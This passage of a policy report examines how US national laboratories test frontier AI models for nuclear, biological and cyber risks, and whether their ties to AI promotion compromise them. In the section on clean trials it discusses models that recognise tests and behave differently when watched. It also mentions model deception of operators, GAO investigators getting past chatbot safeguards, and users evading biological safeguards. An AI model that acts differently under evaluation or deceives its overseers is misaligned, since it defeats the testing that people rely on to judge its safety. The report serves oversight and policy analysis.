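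In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) dropped the vision and voice features after early volunteers found them distracting. The model's output also repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. For the final version of the study, the researchers used a different model, ChatGPT o1, and recruited only novices.

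Ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of biology laboratory work tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use o1. Each person could try twice.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
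| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The group with o1 did better in every row, but the final difference was one person, which could easily be chance. The researchers say the study was too small for statistically significant results. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and three of the five people without o1 finished, which left little room for o1 to improve the results. The study is better evidence that a laboratory can run such a test than that o1 makes novices more dangerous.

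A firmer answer requires something like the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which was run outside the national laboratories. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and half also had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, the most demanding measure, though the results leaned in the models' favor.

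Trials with people are also slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing one, getting ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, so nobody could run one for every new model. o1 was about a year old when their paper appeared in December 2025. They recommend running a few large experiments to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building quick automated tests around those points.

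### Tests of AI systems under attack

The NNSA and Los Alamos examined whether a person could use a model to cause harm. Several other laboratory projects examine whether an attacker could tamper with a model that others depend on, such as one that helps run a power grid.

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research uses a tool called Lantern to study such attacks. The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that human assessments take many months, which is too long for an agency that has to deploy a system within a month. His team was preparing a second tool, Photon, to evaluate large numbers of models. Begoli also said that researchers still do not fully understand how AI models make decisions or know all their vulnerabilities.

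In April 2026, Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office opened the Mjölnir testbed for models used in the energy sector. Users upload a model and run simulated attacks on it, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). The results show how easily an attacker could make the model behave unsafely or leak private data, and users can compare models. The intended users include utilities, grid operators, equipment vendors and research organizations, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

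The Mjölnir testbed could help a utility choose between two products. But a good score would not show that a frontier model refuses to help a terrorist, because it was not built to measure that. Sandia's related project, STAISYS, evaluates AI in simulated energy infrastructure. It was still under way in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*.

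### Which testing continues

The broadest government effort is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up in November 2024. It has survived a change of administration. The founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, along with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to work together on developing evaluations and running red-teaming exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and other risks. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST's account does not list which laboratory tested which model or what anyone found.

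The future of the NNSA's testing is less clear. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told the Energy Department to develop rapid testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the NNSA. The Department of Energy's *AI* says that the department, through the NNSA, leads the government's safety testing of frontier models for those risks. But in June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), whose public text does not give the NNSA that task.

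The new memorandum directs the Secretary of Energy and several other officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming. A classified annex was due within 90 days. The NNSA's testing could continue under the partnerships or the annex, but a lawmaker could not confirm that from the public text.

Limited AI infrastructure also prevented the NNSA from evaluating models quickly for nuclear threats, the agency said in a request to the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The fund invested $28.4 million in three NNSA projects, one for evaluating AI models and two for wildfires and radiological emergencies. The work began in December 2025, and the NNSA had committed $7.8 million of the money by April 2026, according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*.

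### Where the laboratories' expertise is strongest

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because a university or private company could build a good test of a model's general physics knowledge but could not reliably grade the model's answers about bombs.

The laboratories have substantial expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but so do others. The Energy Department says it coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has published an unreleased model's scores on tests of practical virology and molecular biology. The NSA leads the government's new cyber evaluations. This overlap lets lawmakers compare a laboratory's result with someone else's.

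The laboratories are less established in testing for deception and loss of control. Oak Ridge's Lantern and Livermore's Mjölnir both deal mainly with outsiders who manipulate a model, but a model may deceive without any attacker. Staff who are good at finding weaknesses to manipulation will not necessarily know how to look for deception.

Laboratory staff have started working on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October 2026, the Energy Department released a free package of guidance that includes advice on AI safety and on evaluating and monitoring agents. Researchers from Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley led the team that wrote it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). The package helps scientists build and check their own systems, but it does not measure whether a frontier model would deceive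 its operators.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, cites outside testing for these risks by METR, a private nonprofit evaluator, in its system card (a report of test results) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cyber evaluations had made it less certain.

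### What 300 clean trials prove

If laboratory staff make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model without success, the model could still give such help in about 1 percent of attempts.

A model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of passing any single trial. Its chance of passing all 300 is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. Statisticians usually want 95 percent confidence before they rule something out, so 300 clean trials are only just enough to rule out failure rates above 1 percent.

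If a model completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

A 1 percent failure rate may not be reassuring, because someone who made 100 independent attempts on such a model would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

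The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's classifier, which raised no false alarms in testing. If the test used about 300 prompts, the published percentages imply that only around 80 were harmless. With so few, the actual false alarm rate could be nearly 4 percent. On a service where most conversations about nuclear topics are innocent, that rate could produce far more false alarms than real cases, as in the polygraph committee's example.

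The calculation also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. Three hundred rewordings of one question might amount to only a few independent trials. If attackers later find a new way around the safeguards, the trials will not have tested it.

Models that can recognize a test cause a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way during testing as it does afterward, but a model that recognizes a test might refuse requests it would otherwise answer, or withhold information. If it recognized all 300 trials, the clean record would show only how it behaves when tested. Its failure rate in ordinary use could be 1 percent or 30 percent, and another 3,000 trials that it recognized would not show which.

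If the model recognized only half of the trials as tests, the other 150 would still be informative, and the limit would rise to about 2 percent. But the staff usually couldn't make that correction, because they wouldn't know which trials the model had recognized. Laboratory evaluations may be especially easy to spot, since few ordinary users ask a long series of expert questions about weapons. Testers can make their prompts look more like everyday use and compare the results with monitoring data from after release, but neither method guarantees that the model behaved normally in the test.

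### From a laboratory to a lawmaker

A lawmaker who learns of a classified result will usually get much less information than the testers had. In a hypothetical test, staff at a weapons laboratory try 200 times to get a new model to help with one part of a weapons task. The model gives usable help six times, but in two of those cases the same help was easy to find online.

| Who hears about it | What they might learn | What they can't check |
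|---|---|---|
| The testers | All 200 prompts and answers, with scores | They have the full record |
| Energy Department officials | Six usable answers in 200 attempts, four of them better than public sources, with a few examples | Whether the testers scored the other answers correctly |
| Committee members in a closed briefing | The model gave some help beyond public sources | How often it did so, and in how many attempts |
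| Other members and the public | Officials have concerns about the model | What the concerns are, and which version of the model they apply to |

A good briefing could include much more than this, but the members who attend still cannot ask a university scientist afterward whether four answers in 200 is a lot. Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, but their aides need security clearances, so the aide who knows most about AI may have to stay outside. Two members could leave the same briefing with opposite views, and neither could cite the evidence when they argue in public.

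Public summaries can leave out important qualifications even when nothing is secret. In July 2025, five months before the biology paper came out, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) said that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". It did not mention that only ten people had taken part. The paper says only that the results are consistent with uplift and that measuring it would take more participants. A congressional aide who read only the summary would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

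Congress may also never see the results. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a classified process for assessing the cyber abilities of AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It allows officials to share assessments with developers but does not require them to report any to Congress. It does not name the Energy Department or its laboratories among the bodies that design the process.

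The administration finished the rules for these reviews by early August but still had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's report to lawmakers, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

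### Secrecy and outside checking

Some secrecy is necessary. A full record of a nuclear evaluation would contain a model's answers and expert judgments about which ones were right. A bomb maker could learn a lot from the judgments alone, because it can be hard to know which public information to believe. Publishing the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would let other people use them until the company fixed the weakness.

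There is also a scientific reason to keep test questions private, even in fields with no state secrets. A company could train its next model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would improve without the model becoming any safer.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The text of the Los Alamos biology paper says that one more person in the internet group finished the task on the second attempt, but its table of individual results shows that two did. The error is harmless, and any reader can find it because the paper includes the table. In a classified report, only a few people could have caught it. When a laboratory is counting rare failures, though, one miscounted answer could change the conclusion.

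Mingyan Liu makes a similar argument about the new cyber assessments in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA sets the standard for them and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch errors. Liu proposes that research centers sponsored by the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the work, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time, but the centers already have secure facilities and staff who have worked with the agencies involved.

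The only practical check on nuclear evaluations may be a review by a second national laboratory, as is done for warheads. This would be better at catching technical mistakes than at reassuring a suspicious lawmaker, because both laboratories answer to the same department.

A laboratory can let outsiders check its results without releasing every prompt and answer. It could usually publish the model version, whether the safeguards were on, the number of trials, the scoring method and the uncertainty range without teaching anyone to build a weapon. GAO did something similar in November 2026 after its investigators got past the safeguards of four AI chatbots. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO published its conclusions, withheld its prompts and methods, and acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

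Publishing even summary numbers carries some risk. Attackers would learn from a high failure rate that a model was worth their time, and they might learn from separate totals for each stage of a weapons task where it was most useful. A laboratory could reduce the first risk by waiting to publish until the company had fixed the problem, and the second by publishing a single total for all stages. Lawmakers would then at least know whether "no failures" meant none in 30 trials or none in 3,000.

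## Are the laboratories independent of the AI projects they would judge?

The Energy Department promotes AI, buys computers to run it, works with the companies that make it, and asks Congress for money to build more of it. Its laboratories take part in all of this. Because so many of their own projects depend on AI, a lawmaker could reasonably doubt that they would be quick to report a serious danger found in their tests.

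The conflict of interest could matter even if nobody falsified anything. Before a test, managers decide which risks to look for. Afterward they decide how many usable answers make a model dangerous, and whether the evidence is firm enough to send to Washington. Scientists can honestly disagree on these points, so a manager who wants a favorable result can usually find a defensible reason to wait for one. Three more months of trials might be scientifically justified, but the company could release the model in the meantime.

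### The 2023 proposal

The laboratories were asking for AI money by the summer of 2023, before senators introduced the first TEST AI Act. Their staff had published a 200-page report proposing a large program to develop AI for science, energy and national security. The Manchin–Murkowski bill later directed the department to follow that report. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) describes how department staff drew on the report in congressional briefings, including one for the whole Senate organized by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader.

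Rick Stevens of Argonne, who helped lead the report, said the program could be several times the size of the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which had paid for a new generation of supercomputers and was about to end. A department advisory committee warned that uncertainty about what would follow was making staff anxious and that many might leave for private companies. The laboratories needed another large project to replace it, and AI was the obvious candidate.

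The report acknowledged that researchers often cannot tell how an AI model reached its conclusion, but it treated this mainly as a practical obstacle "hindering adoption". A safety evaluator would worry at least as much about opaque models already in use.

Stevens argued that only the Energy Department and the NNSA could do this kind of research, but he thought another body should probably take the lead in monitoring and regulating AI. That doesn't rule out the laboratories as evaluators, since testing a model is different from regulating it. Stevens was also not speaking for the department, which had taken no official position on the plan, according to a revised version of Taylor's *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (2023).

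### The Genesis Mission and its partners

In February 2025, nearly 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories spent a day trying AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on problems from their own fields. OpenAI organized the event, according to The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in ‘AI Jam’ with OpenAI, Anthropic*. The scientists mostly tested whether the models were useful for tasks such as planning experiments and writing code. Energy Secretary Chris Wright joined OpenAI's president at Oak Ridge that day and wrote that AI development "is a race that the United States must win."

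That November, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the program's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Secretary carries out the program within the department, and the President's science adviser leads it across the government. The department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Secretary is also to set up partnerships with outside organizations that have advanced AI.

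On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, as well as the chipmakers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). These were memorandums of understanding, which set out an intention to work together, and the announcement mentioned no payments. Deseret News had named five companies whose models were probably large enough to fall under the ATOMIC Act, and all of them except Meta signed these agreements.

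The Genesis Mission now also includes some of the testing. *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Livermore's Mjölnir testbed, which checks energy-sector models for weaknesses, is part of the effort to advance the mission. The NNSA would have a similar double role. It would run the nuclear tests of frontier models under the ATOMIC Act, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes plans for it to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of nuclear weapon components.

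### Who pays, and what each side receives

Taxpayers provide most of the funding, though the executive order committed no money. The funding comes mostly from the department's regular appropriations or from money the laboratories may spend on research of their own choosing, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A budget law of July 2025 added $150 million for the department's civilian AI work and $115 million for the NNSA.

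The laboratories are among the main recipients of the Department of Energy's AI funding. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the department awarded $320 million in December 2025, largely to its laboratories. Argonne received $30 million of it for a consortium that will build "self-improving AI models", according to the department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). When the department chose its first 278 Genesis projects in July 2026, its laboratories led 87 of them and companies led 19, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.

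The companies mostly contribute things other than cash. By July 2026 they and other partners had committed more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). By late November the industry total was $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

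| Arrangement | What the government side gives | What the companies give | What the companies get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trials, February 2025 | Scientists' time | Access to their models | Use of the models by nearly 1,000 researchers |
| Shared supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne | Sites and a share of the investment | Machines and capital | A share of the computing power |
| Genesis consortium | Work with all 17 laboratories | $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support | Research partnerships |
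| Genesis research awards | Federal grants | Staff and technology | Grants, and usually ownership of what their teams invent |

Accounts of who funds the supercomputer deals differ slightly. A Department of Energy official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and the department would host the machines (Cherney, 2025, *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*). The department describes investment by both sides. For fiscal 2027, it asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office. The money would help run three of the shared machines and upgrade the laboratories that house them (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*).

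Businesses have traditionally funded very little of the laboratories' research. The industry commitments to Genesis are nearly ten times what companies spent on research at all 41 federally funded centers in fiscal 2025, and more than five times the $467.8 million that Senate appropriators proposed for Genesis work in fiscal 2027. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the companies' importance, because the commitments may be spread over several years and a computing credit can cost a company much less than its stated value. But a laboratory that plans its research around a company's model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it receives no cash.

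The laboratories can fairly say that they have no commercial stake in any one model. The department has signed agreements with competing developers, and it says that products built for the Genesis Mission will not depend on one company's technology. This is a good reason to trust a laboratory that ranks one company's model as more dangerous than another's. It is less reason to trust a laboratory to report that all frontier models are too dangerous to release, because that finding would hurt every partner and the Genesis Mission too.

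The partnerships also give the laboratories knowledge they could hardly get any other way. Staff who use a model every day learn where it fails, and the NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude took place because Anthropic agreed to them. Without partnerships, the laboratories might be more independent but know much less. But access that depends on a company's agreement can end. A company that dislikes a published result may find reasons to give the laboratory its next model late, and a laboratory that expects this may soften its report. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would largely remove that pressure by making access compulsory.

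The size of the conflict also depends on what the laboratory is testing. The department is responsible for protecting nuclear weapons secrets and would share the blame if a chatbot revealed them, so it has a strong reason to look hard for nuclear risks. It has less reason to look hard for loss of control, because Genesis relies on AI agents working with little supervision. A laboratory that found such agents could not be supervised reliably would be criticizing its own department's plan for science.

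### The Atomic Energy Commission

The department's predecessor had a similar conflict over nuclear power. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb program, including its laboratories. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its accidents. The same commissioners who wanted many reactors built quickly also decided whether each one was safe enough to license. Even when their safety decisions were sound, outsiders had no good way to tell whether enthusiasm for nuclear power had influenced them.

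Some of the warnings came from the commission's own laboratories. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two Livermore scientists, argued that the permitted radiation doses could cause many thousands of extra cancer deaths a year if the whole population received them. The commission disputed their estimate. Tamplin lost most of his staff, and Gofman later left Livermore. Both men believed they were being punished, but the commission and the laboratory denied it. At hearings in 1972 on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after an accident, specialists from Oak Ridge and the commission's Idaho site testified that they doubted some of the commission's assumptions. The commission tightened its rules the following year.

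Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955, lost his job in 1973. He later said his concern about reactor safety was an important reason. He recalled that Chet Holifield, a California Democrat and a leading member of the congressional committee that oversaw the commission, told him that anyone so worried about safety should perhaps leave nuclear energy. Congress was supposed to check the commission, but Holifield was as committed to nuclear power as the commissioners were.

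The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a separate research agency took over the development of nuclear energy. That agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

Congress took the power to license reactors away from the promoters of nuclear energy without also moving the scientists, whose laboratories went to the research agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission often hires the laboratories for safety research, but its own commissioners decide what to do with the results. If Congress divided the work the same way for AI, the laboratories could keep testing models while another body chose the tests, paid for them and decided how to act on the results.

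The comparison with AI is imperfect. The old commission could refuse to license a reactor, but neither the Energy Department nor its laboratories can stop a company from releasing a model. The commission also began with a near monopoly on nuclear knowledge. In AI, private companies know more about their models than the government does, and universities and nonprofit groups can run many of the same tests as the laboratories. A biased laboratory would therefore do less damage than a biased commission, except on questions about nuclear weapons, where few outsiders could check its work. If Congress passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department's conflict of interest would become more like the commission's, because the department would run compulsory tests and propose rules while continuing to promote AI.

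### Directing, defunding or silencing a laboratory

The conflict is harder to manage because the laboratories depend on the executive branch. The Energy Secretary sets priorities for the Genesis Mission within the department. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the mission, oversees the department's basic research, and asks Congress for Genesis money. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he warned at an event in April 2026 that the United States must not fall behind China and did not have the "luxury" of time. A laboratory that recommended delaying a powerful model would contradict its own department's message to Congress.

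The administration has also tried to cut laboratory work that doesn't fit its priorities. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would end what the White House called climate change and "Green New Scam" research. Zhang reports that the request would cut the department's biological and environmental research by 54 percent and close a facility that measures the atmosphere. Much of what remained would focus on AI. An administration that had staked its science policy on AI could likewise cut a testing team whose findings it disliked.

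Congress can stop such cuts, and in this case its committees resisted. The House spending bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, about $1.4 billion more than the President requested, and would give the new AI and quantum office nothing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The Senate appropriators also declined to fund the office as requested. As of late November 2026, the department was still operating under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Appropriations usually cover broad programs, though, so the department could end a small evaluation project without asking Congress.

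Some members of both parties like the Genesis Mission. At a December 2025 hearing, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said that the July 2025 budget law had helped start it. Deborah Ross was enthusiastic too, but said the administration had undermined the program by cutting the department's science and firing "world-class scientists". In July 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether money taken from the National Science Foundation was paying for part of it. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said he wasn't familiar with the details, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*. If Democrats come to see Genesis as the President's project, they may trust the laboratories less, even on nuclear questions.

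A government can also silence a laboratory without cutting its budget. Officials can classify a result or not pass it on. The Genesis order requires the Energy Secretary to report on the program each year to the President, but not to Congress. In 2013 James Doyle, a specialist at Los Alamos, published an article favoring nuclear disarmament after the laboratory's reviewers had cleared it. Managers then decided that it contained classified information, and the laboratory dismissed him the next year. Doyle called the dismissal retaliation, and the laboratory attributed it to layoffs.

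A director who reports bad news has some legal protection. Federal law forbids contractors to punish employees for telling a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But a director could struggle to show that a few usable answers from an AI model amounted to such a danger, and the contractor could give a different reason for dismissing the director. Directors of the weapons laboratories have stronger protection when they discuss the stockpile, but it does not extend to their views on AI models. Nobody, including the President's representatives, may punish or constrain them for telling Congress their professional views on the safety and reliability of the weapons.

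Rivalry between laboratories offers another protection. If Livermore played down a danger, Los Alamos might expose it, just as either could expose a problem with the other's warheads. But Genesis may weaken this check, because all 17 laboratories belong to its consortium and share an interest in its success. Fermilab's director, Norbert Holtkamp, said the mission could encourage researchers to work across institutional lines, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. In October 2026 Oak Ridge won a part in six of 12 larger Genesis awards, and others lead five of those six. This collaboration may be good for science, but a laboratory is less likely to criticize a partner than a competitor.

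### Possible safeguards

Congress could pay for AI evaluations separately from the Genesis Mission. The NNSA's $28.4 million from the Technology Modernization Fund is only partly for evaluating AI, while a single round of Genesis awards came to $320 million. A testing team with its own budget line would not lose money whenever enthusiasm for AI declined, but it would still work under a director who also wanted Genesis grants.

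A stronger version would have another agency pay for the tests, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactor safety. CAISI could choose the models and the questions, hire a weapons laboratory to run the tests, and receive the results at the same time as the Energy Department. The laboratories already do research for other agencies, including the Defense Department. This would protect the tests from the Energy Department's interest in AI but not from the White House, because CAISI is also part of the executive branch.

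Direct reporting to Congress would deal with that problem better. The yearly stockpile assessment is a model, since the directors' reports must reach Congress unchanged. Congress could require the same for AI evaluations, with a classified version if necessary, and give the directors the same protection they have when they speak about warheads. The Energy Secretary could still add comments explaining why a finding was less alarming than it looked. Lawmakers would then have both views, though they would need help judging between them.

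A law could make it harder to delay bad news by requiring each laboratory to publish an unclassified summary within a fixed time after a test, whatever the result. The summary could also list what the laboratory and its department had received from the company in the previous few years, including free computing and model access. Companies might be less willing to volunteer their models on those terms, so the requirement would work best if they also had to provide access. A committee could ask for the list of contributions without waiting for a law.

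## What have the Academies said about AI risks, and how well has it lasted?

The National Academies do not run AI projects for the Energy Department, so their committees can judge AI more freely than the laboratories can. Their main difficulty is that AI changes while a committee is writing about it. Their advice on methods, data and incentives has mostly lasted, but some of their statements about what AI cannot do quickly became outdated.

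The best test is an Academies committee's March 2025 statement that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch. Six months later, scientists reported that AI had written working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. But the committee's formal conclusion covered only biological agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, and the public evidence still supports it.

The National Academies' four most relevant publications on AI risks include two consensus studies, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) and *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The other two are a 2025 report on machine learning in safety-critical settings and a 2026 rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity.

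| Subject | Who asked | Date of request | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of work | Congress | January 2021 | November 2024 |
| Life sciences | President Biden | October 2023 | March 2025 |
| Machine learning and safety | Not named in the Academies' summary | Not given there | 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | No outside body named | Not given | June 2026 |

### The study that Congress requested

Congress ordered the future-of-work study in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. The National Science Foundation supported it with a grant. The National Academy of Sciences released the report nearly four years later, on November 21, 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through that period, so the technology Congress had asked about was very different by the time the report came out.

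The committee wrote that nobody could predict exactly how AI would change or what it would do to the economy, according to Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024). It thought AI could support workers' expertise and create new kinds of valuable work if companies and governments designed it for that purpose. Workshift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers* reports that the committee noted the faster-than-expected adoption of language models and wanted the United States to get better at detecting and responding to changes in the labor market.

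The committee's advice to collect better data doesn't depend on the state of the job market, so it will last longer than the committee's statement that the industrialized world was "awash in jobs". That statement described the labor market at one moment and could become false within a year.

For a lawmaker writing an AI safety bill, though, the report has little to offer about dangerous models, because Congress had asked about workers.

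### What the life-sciences committee was asked

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 called for the life-sciences study, and the Defense Department sponsored it, according to the National Academies. Under the order, the study was to cover how AI could increase biological risks, the dangers of using government data to train models, and how AI could reduce the risks. In their description of the study, the Academies narrowed this to transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics.

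Representatives of the Defense Department and the White House briefed the committee in public on June 21, 2024, nearly eight months after the order. The committee then held three public meetings between August and October. The Academies released the report on March 14, 2025 (Fuller, 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*), 16 and a half months after the order, so almost half of that time had passed before the sponsors' briefing.

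The committee studied AI tools trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures. It left out general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, except where they might help people use the specialized tools. Its members saw no classified information, and the National Academies did not intend the report as a threat assessment.

Because of these limits, the report cannot settle the question for a member of Congress who has heard two witnesses disagree about whether a company's newest chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon. It also has little bearing on a newer problem described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some people had got around biological safeguards on its models. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm.

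### What AI tools could and could not design

The committee considered three kinds of design, from the simplest to the most complex.

The committee found that AI tools could already design new toxins and other single molecules, and rework known ones. A reworked toxin might escape the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The committee expected the damage from such a toxin to be local, because toxins do not spread from person to person. Toxins were slightly outside the committee's main task, which was about transmissible threats.

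The committee was more doubtful that AI could be used to make an existing pathogen more dangerous. Some tools could predict particular features of a virus, but its ability to cause severe disease or spread easily depends on many interactions with its host. Scientists had too little good data on those interactions to train a reliable model.

The committee wrote in its summary that no available tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo", or from scratch, and that no known biological dataset could train a model to do this. It warned that such a capability would be the most significant increase in risk from AI that it had considered.

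The National Academies' formal conclusion, in the body of the report, had more conditions than the sentence in the summary. It applied to the design and construction of biological systems that could replicate as "transmissible biological agents with epidemic or pandemic potential". A virus that infects only bacteria would contradict the summary sentence but not the formal conclusion. Both went through the same review, but a busy aide is more likely to read the summary.

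### The bacteriophage genomes

On September 17, 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, posted a paper on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) with genomes written by AI. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The journal *Science* later published the work.

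The team started with ΦX174, a well-studied phage whose genome is only about 5,400 DNA letters long. The team's AI models produced thousands of candidate genomes. The researchers selected and built nearly 300, and 16 worked, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). A mixture of the 16 killed bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage, so the researchers hope the method will lead to new treatments.

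The table compares the committee's main claims with this work and other later evidence.

| The committee's claim, March 2025 | Later evidence | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools can redesign toxins in ways that may escape DNA screening | Congressional Research Service, citing NIST: current screening might miss AI-designed sequences | Supported |
| No available tool can design a virus from scratch | 16 working phages, based on an existing one | Overtaken, unless "from scratch" has a strict meaning |
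| No known dataset could train a model to design a virus | The team trained its models on phage genomes | Overtaken for phages |
| Designs still need laboratory testing | About 5 percent of the phages tested worked | Supported |
| Tools cannot design and build transmissible agents with epidemic or pandemic potential | The new phages infect bacteria | Still correct on the public evidence |

Whether the phages refute the claim about viruses depends on the meaning of "de novo". The committee defined it elsewhere as design without an existing example. The Stanford team had an example, ΦX174, so a strict reader could say that nobody has yet done what the committee thought impossible. But Brian Hie, a co-author who created the AI tool, said the team wanted it to generate each genome from end to end and "didn't add anything". Most lawmakers would call the result a virus designed by AI.

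The committee also wrote "currently", so its statement was about early 2025. The phage paper doesn't settle whether the statement was true then, because a model can have an ability for months before anyone tests it in a laboratory. The broad claim is best judged as reasonable on the evidence the committee had, but out of date by September.

The claim was qualified with "currently," but readers can still repeat it after it is out of date. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, stated in February that no AI tool could design a working virus from scratch. It attributed the finding to the Academies and did not mention the phages. A congressional aide could easily make the same mistake.

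It is harder to say how close the phage work brings anyone to making a dangerous human virus. Samuel King, the paper's first author, told Live Science (*AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*) that the method takes a lot of time and expertise and does not currently make dangerous uses easier. He has an interest in defending his method, but his point fits the committee's view that building and testing remain major obstacles. The team also excluded viruses that infect people from the training data.

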